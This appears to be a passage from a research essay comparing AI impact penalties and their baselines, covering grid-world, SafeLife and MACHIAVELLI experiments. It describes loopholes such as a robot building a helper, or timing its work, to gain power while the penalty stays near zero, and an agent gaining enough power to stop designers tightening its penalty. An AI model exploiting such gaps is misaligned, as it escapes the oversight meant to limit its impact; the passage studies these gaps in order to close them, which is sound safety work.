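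A resource count taken over the whole world can fill this gap. Suppose the designer counts the keys missing from the rack instead of the keys in the robot's hands. The count for HELPER is then 5, or 1 on the common scale. With the maximum rule and λ = 1, HELPER scores 0.9 and the original CAREFUL scores 1.0, so the robot rejects HELPER. HELPER's mean reading is 0.25, so the mean rule needs λ above 3.6 to reject it.

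The new count also helps in the harder version of the example, in which CAREFUL includes two spare keys. Limits of 0.4 on each measure now permit only CAREFUL, whereas before they also permitted HELPER. With the mean, the robot chooses CAREFUL when λ is between 6 and 10. With the maximum, still no λ works, because of SWAP.

All this assumes the designer compares the number of missing keys with a world in which the robot never acted. Under a stepwise baseline that looks only one step ahead, no key has moved when the robot finishes building the helper. By the time the helper takes the keys, the robot is doing nothing, as it would be in the baseline. A world-based count therefore needs either the plain inaction baseline or a stepwise one that looks far enough ahead to include the theft.

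The count also treats everyone alike. If the robot's job is to let a lodger in, the key the robot gives her raises the count as much as a key held by the helper. A designer could list who may hold which keys, but the measure would then depend on one household's arrangements.

### Simple measures or specific ones?

A commenter under Armstrong's post thought the loophole arose from the same difficulty, because the formula for attainable utility doesn't distinguish helpers from people. He considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing, so that the penalty would depend only on how attainable a goal is after the robot acts. But the robot would then have a reason to stop people from getting good at that goal. He compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends on the son's age and much else. He expected that a robust measure for complex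 environments would have to encode facts about the particular environment.

Turner disagreed, replying that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments. He also called responsibility a distraction, because he thought the conceptual solution to measuring impact was quite simple. The evidence on scaling doesn't settle the question of helpers. Turner and others tested attainable utility in SafeLife, a richer game, but he said in another discussion that nobody has to worry there about the agent gaining power over other agents. The commenter has the better case on helpers so far, since counting keys across a household is a specific measure of the kind the commenter had in mind.

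Turner also tried a repair that kept the measure simple. He replaced the auxiliary rewards with the agent's own task reward and penalised only increases in the agent's ability to earn it. If a robot builds a helper to do better at its task and the helper works, the penalty should rise. The robot can't hide the gain by holding some unrelated score constant.

Krakovna objected that this measure misses ordinary damage. She imagined an AI system that designs viruses in a laboratory, where an accidental release could kill most people without helping the system design more viruses. The penalty would discourage the system from reading biology textbooks but not from causing the release. This is a strong reason not to use the measure alone, but a weaker reason against combining it with RR, which would penalize the pandemic as a huge loss of reachable states.

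Armstrong also described a loophole in the repair, though Turner credits someone called Ofer with noticing it first. Suppose a helper takes five turns to build. The robot programs it to hold up all work for one turn if it is ready after five turns, but to start at once if it is ready after six. Pausing construction for a turn then doesn't delay the work, so at every step the robot can do equally well whether it builds or waits, and the penalty is zero. Turner accepted that this was unsolved, but he expected a better design to deal with it because earlier objections that people had thought fatal to attainable utility had turned out to be fixable.

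### Faults that come from the baseline

Measures can also fail together because they share a baseline, even when no helper is involved. Turner and colleagues describe each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. Comparing everything with the starting state assumes that the world already suits them. The inaction baseline assumes that it will suit them as long as the robot stays out of the way. The stepwise baseline assumes that people keep adjusting to what the robot does.

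Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues help separate faults of the baseline from faults of the measure. The table shows what the robot did in three of their worlds. "Return measure" is the simpler measure of whether the robot can get back to the baseline state.

| World | Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | RR and attainable utility | Takes the sushi | Safe | Safe |
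| Vase | Discounted RR | Safe | Puts the vase back | Safe |
| Box | RR and attainable utility | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Box | Return measure | Jams the box | Jams the box | Jams the box |

In the box world, a better measure fixes the problem and the baseline makes no difference, but the opposite is true in the sushi world. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the robot takes the dish away to reduce its penalty. This fault is called *interference*. Without a penalty, the robot mostly left the sushi alone. The return measure also avoided interference, but only because it was at its maximum whatever the robot did. Switching from RR to attainable utility didn't help, and neither would averaging them.

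The vase world shows *offsetting*, where the robot puts the rescued vase back on the belt because the vase is broken in the inaction baseline. Used alone, undiscounted RR with losses only gave no penalty for moving the vase, since the robot could reverse the move, so there was nothing to offset. But adding this measure to attainable utility wouldn't remove the incentive. The RR penalty would be zero whether or not the robot put the vase back, while the attainable utility penalty would fall if it did, lowering both the mean and the maximum of the two.

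Naiff and Goel describe a further problem with offsetting. An agent may already have had a large impact, perhaps because it started work before anyone gave it a penalty. The inaction baseline then gives it an incentive to reverse as much of that impact as possible, however much harm the reversal does.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset, but some offsetting is useful. In an example Lindner et al. take from Krakovna et al., a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. With a stepwise baseline that looks ahead, the robot incurs the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty. If the penalty counts changes in both directions, closing the door may add to it, because saving the vase is a change from the baseline, in which the vase breaks.

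Whichever power measure is used, the robot still needs a way to decide which effects to undo. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The robot would leave alone anything caused by completing the task, such as the rescued vase being intact, and could undo its other effects, such as the open door. They know how to make this distinction for tasks with a clear end state, but not for tasks in which the robot earns reward continuously.

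Another idea from the paper with the front-door example is to keep the inaction baseline and reward the robot in every state where the task is complete, so that it would lose reward by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the robot a reason to avoid shutdown, because it would keep earning reward after finishing the task.

With the stepwise baseline, the penalty can miss *delayed effects*. If the robot puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. Attainable utility and RR hardly change, because the robot could still take the vase off. By the time the vase breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Looking further ahead fixes this for both measures, but it causes another problem if the robot is assumed to do nothing after its action. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a robot jumps, and the predicted effects include a bad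 landing that it would actually have avoided. They recommend assuming that the robot follows its own policy instead. Armstrong also considers this, and treats it as another kind of inaction baseline once a helper exists.

### The same null action and the same model

Every baseline that relies on inaction also needs a definition of doing nothing. If an agent driving a car on a winding road stops acting at any moment, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Changing the measure doesn't help, because a penalty based on attainable utility, RR, empowerment or a count of clean seats would still compare the outcome with a wrecked car.

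If the penalty counts both increases and decreases in power, an agent driving a car incurs a large penalty each time it turns the wheel, because doing nothing would lead to a crash. Krakovna noted in her discussion with Armstrong that this gives the agent a reason to build a helper. The helper can drive while the agent does nothing, so the agent avoids a new penalty at every bend. Following the road safely would be a better baseline, but someone has to design such a policy for each task.

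The measures also share a world model, so an error in it can affect all of them. Suppose the robot's model treats a locked door as a solid wall. When the robot picks up the key, attainable utility, RR and empowerment all stay the same, because the model contains nothing behind the wall. A fourth measure calculated from the same model would also miss the key, but a count based on the building's access log would register it. Krakovna and colleagues' results can't be used to judge how serious this problem is, because their experiments used a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the robot did nothing.

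Even a perfect model causes problems when small actions have large and unpredictable effects. Suppose next month's weather will be one of four equally likely kinds, and the robot's walk to the shop disturbs the air enough to affect which one occurs. If the penalty compares the actual month with one imagined month without the walk, the weather will differ with probability 3/4. The robot can avoid the penalty only by never going anywhere. Lindner and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for agents that predict the details well.

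They suggest comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did. Each kind of weather has a probability of 1/4 with or without the walk, so the penalty is zero. A robot that deliberately caused a storm would raise its probability from 1/4 to 1, a shift of 0.75. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that implemented this idea. A measure that ignores the weather, such as a key count, would also avoid the false alarm but would miss the deliberate storm.

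### Choosing measures that fail for different reasons

A designer can therefore vary the baseline and the source of the data as well as the formula. For example, RR and attainable utility could share a stepwise baseline that looks ahead, while the count of missing keys uses the plain inaction baseline and comes from the access log. The first two would give the robot no reason to put the vase back on the belt. The key count would give it a reason to undo some of its effects, but mostly by returning keys, which the designer probably wants. The count would also include any keys a helper takes, even if the robot's model is wrong about the doors. No one seems to have tested such a mixture. It would still fail if the job was to give the lodger a key, since the robot could collect its reward and then take the key back.

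A fixed limit needs neither a baseline nor a null action. The designer could rule out any plan that leaves more than two keys missing from the rack. This excludes HELPER without anyone working out what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But if the residents are about to borrow three keys themselves, the only plans within the limit are those in which the robot stops them, so a fixed limit can cause the same interference as the starting-state baseline.

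## Experiments with penalties built from many measures

No published experiment has tested all four power measures together. The closest experiments add up many scores of one kind, such as how well an agent could do on each of several random goals, or the ratings of several language models.

### Random goals in small grid worlds

Each auxiliary reward in attainable utility preservation (AUP) adds a measure to the penalty. In their five grid worlds, Turner and colleagues varied the number of random auxiliary rewards for the agent that learned by trial and error. They scored each agent 1 for finishing the task and −2 for causing the harm, but the agent saw only the score for finishing. Adding rewards reduced the harm without making the agent worse at its task. They found that five were enough in the world with the crate.

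The same experiments compared different lists of goals, but only indirectly. Relative reachability (RR) effectively uses one auxiliary reward for each state, while AUP uses a few random ones, but the version of RR tested also ignored gains and used the plain inaction baseline. To separate these differences, the experiments also changed one AUP setting at a time. Every penalized agent in the table planned ahead with a perfect model.

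| Agent | Worlds passed | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | 5 | Nowhere |
| AUP, losses only | 4 | Off-switch |
| AUP, inaction baseline | 4 | Vase on the belt |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | 3 | Off-switch, pallet |
| RR | 3 | Off-switch, vase on the belt |
| No penalty | 2 | Crate, person, off-switch |

RR failed only in the two worlds where AUP failed once it ignored gains or used the inaction baseline. The choice of goals therefore seems to have made no difference, which fits Krakovna and colleagues' finding that the two measures nearly always led to the same behaviour. Adding RR to AUP couldn't have helped in these worlds, because AUP alone passed every test. It might have made the results worse, because RR's baseline gives the robot a reason to put the vase back on the belt.

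Each of these worlds contains only one kind of harm, so they are a poor test of whether a varied list helps. Turner and colleagues speculated, but didn't test, that a few goals related to the task would be enough to make an agent cautious in worlds it can only partly observe. They imagined training a factory robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. When the robot later got a more ambitious job, its penalty would use what it had learned about those three tasks.

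### One goal in a larger world

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in a large grid is alive or dead, and what happens to it at the next step depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red cells. Green cells don't affect its reward, so damage to green patterns is the side effect. The researchers measured this damage by comparing the green cells at the end of each episode with those that would have been there without the agent.

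SafeLife has billions of states, too many for the agent to learn about a reward that gives each state its own random number. The researchers instead trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and rebuild them, on 100,000 frames of random play. It compressed each frame into one number, which was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain, then 3.9 million steps learning the task under the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The training schedule differed slightly in the third task. The table compares this agent with one trained with the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

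| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Add grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Add grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Add grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A single goal that nobody had chosen for the purpose thus prevented between a quarter and nearly three quarters of the damage. But the agents played the same levels they had trained on, and the results varied with the random choice of levels.

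How well the penalty reduced side effects depended on the kind of goal it used. Turner and colleagues tried a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image, a goal with no learned structure. It cut side effects by 48% in the task with yellow cells but had no effect when the agent had to remove red cells. They then had the autoencoder compress each frame into 4, 16 or 64 numbers and used a random weighted sum of those. With eight training levels, side-effect scores were between 2.49 and 2.91 for these richer goals, compared with 2.19 when the autoencoder produced a single number. The richer goals were harder to learn, so the agent probably had worse estimates of what it could attain.

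The result most relevant to a combined penalty comes from a test with one, two, four and eight auxiliary rewards. Using one reward worked well, but using more than two worked poorly, the opposite of what happened in the small grid worlds. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who offered no explanation.

Their set-up suggests that the extra goals weren't new. The autoencoder apparently still compressed each frame into one number in this test, so all eight auxiliary rewards would have been that number or a multiple of it, and would have ranked situations in the same order. With perfect estimates, eight rewards would give the same penalty as one, apart from a constant factor. Adding goals only increased the number of separately trained networks estimating the same thing. On this reading, the result is weak evidence about whether variety helps, but it suggests that estimation errors can spoil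 a penalty with many terms.

The absolute values may be part of the problem. Suppose an action changes nothing, but each network's estimate of the change has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. With one network, the action gets an average penalty of 0.8. With eight independent networks it still gets 0.8, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. Waiting gets a penalty of zero, because the agent compares each action with waiting. So every harmless action lowers the agent's reward by about 0.8λ more than waiting does, however many networks there are. If the networks all estimate the same goal, the designer can average their estimates before taking the absolute value, which lowers the penalty to 0.28. Averaging first doesn't work if the networks estimate different goals, because real gains and losses would then cancel too.

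The paper also tested a simple world-based measure, the number of cells that differ from the starting state. In the task with more green patterns and in the task with red cells, this penalty prevented more damage than AUP, though the agent earned less reward. That isn't very impressive, because nothing in those levels changes by itself, so counting changed cells is nearly the same as counting damage. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward, while the agent with AUP did well. The two penalties had different weaknesses, as a designer would want when combining penalties, but the paper didn't combine them.

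### Impact as a separate objective

A designer can also keep the impact measure separate from the task score. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) gave its agent two objectives, completing the task and having a low impact on its surroundings. The agent chose actions by *lexicographic* rules, which compare actions on one objective first and use the other when the first doesn't decide between them. The impact objective was *potential-based*, which means that each state has a number and the agent is rewarded or penalised for changes in that number. The agent is therefore penalised once for breaking something, and repairing it cancels the penalty.

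They compared several of these rules with an ordinary single-objective agent in worlds where the task reward left out part of what the designers wanted. They report that the potential-based reward helped, but also that these rules interact badly with noisy estimates, a problem no one had described before.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A robot can take two routes to the kitchen, worth 5 and 10 points of task reward. Both have a true impact of zero, but the robot's learned estimates are 0.01 and 0.02. If it compares impact first, it takes the worse route because the estimates differ by 0.01. With an ordinary penalty, it would take the better route at any λ below 500. The designer could tell the robot to ignore differences smaller than 0.05, but then it would also ignore real harms that small and could cause one at every step.

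The framework that Vamplew and colleagues built on allows any number of safety objectives, but they used only one. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert suggest that learning with many objectives might be seen as an extension of low-impact learning, which has two objectives. If a designer ranked four power measures and applied them in that order, noise could determine the choice at each stage.

### Adjusting λ to observed harm

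*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, contains the most developed test of a penalty that adds up several different judgements. At each step, the agent gives every available action a score U. Several *scorers* also rate the actions, and one action a₀ is a cautious default, such as waiting. The penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the rating from scorer i. This has the same form as the AUP penalty, but a scorer can be anything that produces a number, including a power measure or a language model. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ. Someone then observes how much harm the action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ changes accordingly:

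λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm at step t, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η controls how fast λ changes. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a harmful step raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. So λ stays level when one step in ten is harmful.

The method has a guarantee with a short proof. Let λ̄ be a value at which the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain by departing from the default. Such a value exists if there are finitely many situations and every other action has a penalty above zero. Whenever λ is at or above λ̄, the agent takes the default, which the proof assumes is harmless, so λ doesn't rise any further. If λ starts no higher than λ̄ + η, it can therefore never exceed λ̄ + η. Adding up the changes in λ over T steps gives

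average harm = α + (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT) ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

The last term shrinks as T grows. Suppose λ̄ is 0.8, λ starts at zero, and α and η are both 0.1. The bound is 19% after 100 steps, 10.9% after 1,000 and 10.09% after 10,000. The proof doesn't depend on how situations arise, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses them.

### Two text games

Overman and Bayati tried the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. The player has about five choices at each point. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each choice would be. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the scorers, and each rated the choices on one concern: harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or trust. In separate calls, Sonnet counted each choice's ethical violations in thirteen categories, such as deception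 and spying. A choice's harm was its number of violations minus the lowest number among the choices at that point.

They ran each setting ten times for 100 steps, starting with λ at zero.

| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
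| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

With a target of 10%, the method halved violations in *Hero of Kendrickstone* and reduced the reward by 9%, though this reduction is uncertain because the 5-point difference is smaller than the typical variation between runs. In *Pendragon Rising*, it cut violations by 73% and the reward by 24%. Violation rates somewhat above the target are to be expected after only 100 steps. The controller also raised λ higher when the target was stricter, as intended. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, peak λ averaged 0.49 for the 15% target and 0.82 for the 5% target.

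These games made the scorers' task much easier. The player can't do nothing, so Overman and Bayati used the choice with the fewest violations as the default. The scorers only had to detect that another choice differed from one already known to be the least harmful. A designer of a power penalty would rarely have such a default. Overman and Bayati's definition of harm also allows values above 1 when a choice has several extra violations, so the guarantee would need rescaling before it strictly applied.

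### The same measures with a fixed λ

A grid world experiment in the paper's appendix separates the effect of adjusting λ from that of the measures. An agent crosses a 10-by-12 grid containing eight species of animal and does harm when it steps onto a cell with animals in it. The animals become common and rare again over a 50-step cycle that represents the seasons. The penalty uses eight auxiliary rewards, one for avoiding harm to each species, and the default action is to stay put. One agent has a fixed λ of 0.2, as in ordinary AUP, and the other adjusts λ to a target of 22.5%.

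Over five runs of 1,000 steps each, the two agents did harm about equally often, on 22.5% of steps with the fixed λ and 22.9% with the adjusted one. The agent with the adjusted λ earned more reward (70 versus 62). Its rate of harm also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.3. Both agents used the same eight measures, so the gain came entirely from adjusting λ.

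Overman and Bayati also compared the two agents on 70-step trips. In summer, when animals were common, the fixed-λ agent harmed 88 animals and once waited 24 steps in a row, while the adjusted-λ agent harmed 61 and waited at most 14. In winter, the fixed-λ agent harmed only 19 animals, but it stood still for up to 33 steps and visited 19 cells. The adjusted-λ agent harmed 55 and visited 36 cells. Over both trips, the adjusted-λ agent harmed slightly more animals, 116 compared with 107. The controller reacts only to whether a step harms any animals, so it treats a step that harms one the same as a step that harms ten.

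These auxiliary rewards also reflect much more knowledge of what could be harmed than Turner and colleagues' random ones, since together they cover every species in the harm count. Experiments in this world therefore can't test what happens when all the measures miss the same thing.

### How much the scorers contributed

The paper also varied the number of scorers in a coding test. At the strictest target, 5%, the rate of harm was 7.1% with one scorer and 4.7% with ten. Using ten scorers brought the rate closer to the target, but one was already within about two percentage points of it.

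The proof suggests why. It assumes that every action other than the default has a penalty above zero, but not that harmful actions have higher penalties than harmless ones. A scorer that gives 1 to every action except the default would satisfy this assumption, even though its scores don't depend on harm. λ would rise until the agent took the default often enough to meet the target. Meeting the target is therefore not evidence that the scorers distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

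Good scorers increase the reward the agent can earn at a given rate of harm. Suppose a robot gets a long series of jobs, each worth 1 point. It can do half of them only by causing harm, and it can refuse any job for 0 points. The target is to cause harm in 10% of all jobs. If the scorers penalise the harmful jobs and barely penalise the others, the robot does all the harmless jobs and a fifth of the harmful ones, earning 0.6 points per job offered. If the scorers penalise all jobs equally, the robot has to refuse four fifths of all jobs to meet the same target, and earns 0.2 points per job offered.

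A fair test of combining measures would therefore compare the rewards earned with one scorer, several scorers and an uninformative scorer, at equal rates of harm. Overman and Bayati's text-game experiments used all five scorers together and didn't include this comparison. They show that a designer can control the rate of observed harm by adjusting λ, even with imperfect scorers. They don't show that a penalty with five scorers is better than a penalty with one, and none of the five scorers measured power.

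### What observed harm can't control

The controller reacts to harm only after someone notices it. If inspectors notice only half the harmful steps, the controller will keep the rate they notice at 10% while the real rate is 20%. Overman and Bayati prove that random mistakes matter little over a long run, because they mostly cancel out, but a consistent bias doesn't go away.

Delays in detecting harm matter more for power than for rude remarks in a text game. Harm can't raise λ until it is detected. If detection can take up to D steps, the bound rises by D/T. If a robot builds a helper that does visible damage only 500 steps later, the delay adds 50 percentage points to the bound over 1,000 steps and 5 points over 10,000.

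The guarantee also limits an average, and Overman and Bayati say it isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. If an agent takes over a company's computers once in 10,000 steps and does no other harm, its rate of harm is 0.01%, far below any target in these experiments. A more basic problem is that the controller raises λ only after it detects harm. Suppose λ starts at zero, and a harmful action has a penalty of 1 and earns 0.9 more than the default. With α and η at 0.1, the agent takes that action ten times before λ is high enough to stop it. This may be acceptable for broken vases, but an agent that gains enough power the first time could prevent the designer from raising λ.

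The other two assumptions are that the default action is harmless and that every other action has a penalty above zero. The first fails for an agent that is driving a car if its default is to do nothing, and the second fails for a robot that could choose HELPER.

### The missing experiment

A direct test could begin in worlds small enough for researchers to compute all four power measures exactly. The existing grid worlds cover breakage, offsetting and the off-switch. The researchers would need to add a world with keys to take and another where the agent can build a helper. They would also have to decide in advance which changes in power count as unwanted, and judge every penalty by that standard.

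Four measures can form four penalties with a single measure and eleven with two or more. Testing each of the eleven with three ways of combining its measures (the mean, the maximum and separate limits) would bring the total to 37 versions. At first, every version should use the same baseline and count both gains and losses. Otherwise, differences in these settings would be mistaken for differences between the measures, as in Turner and colleagues' comparison of AUP with RR. A later round could vary the baselines.

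The versions also have to be equally useful. An agent that stands still causes no side effects, and in SafeLife a high λ made the agent stop moving. The researchers could tune λ, or the limits, separately for each version until the agent finishes, say, 90% of its tasks, and then compare how much unwanted power it gains. Versions that never reach 90% would count as failures. A penalty built from four separate lists of random goals would be a useful comparison. If it did as well as the penalty built from four different measures, the benefit would come from having more terms, and the designer wouldn't need to compute empowerment.

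Finally, the experiments should vary how many plans the agent compares. None of the experiments above did this systematically, though the studies of reward-model ensembles did vary the number of answers compared. The researchers could let the agent choose among 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000 random plans, and record the unwanted power of the plan it picks. If one plan in 10,000 gains unwanted power that all four measures miss, an agent that compares 100 plans has a 1% chance of finding one, so the combined penalty would look almost perfect. At 10,000 plans the chance is 63%, and at 100,000 it is nearly certain. With six levels of search, the 37 versions make 222 settings for each world, which is a modest amount of computing for worlds of this size.
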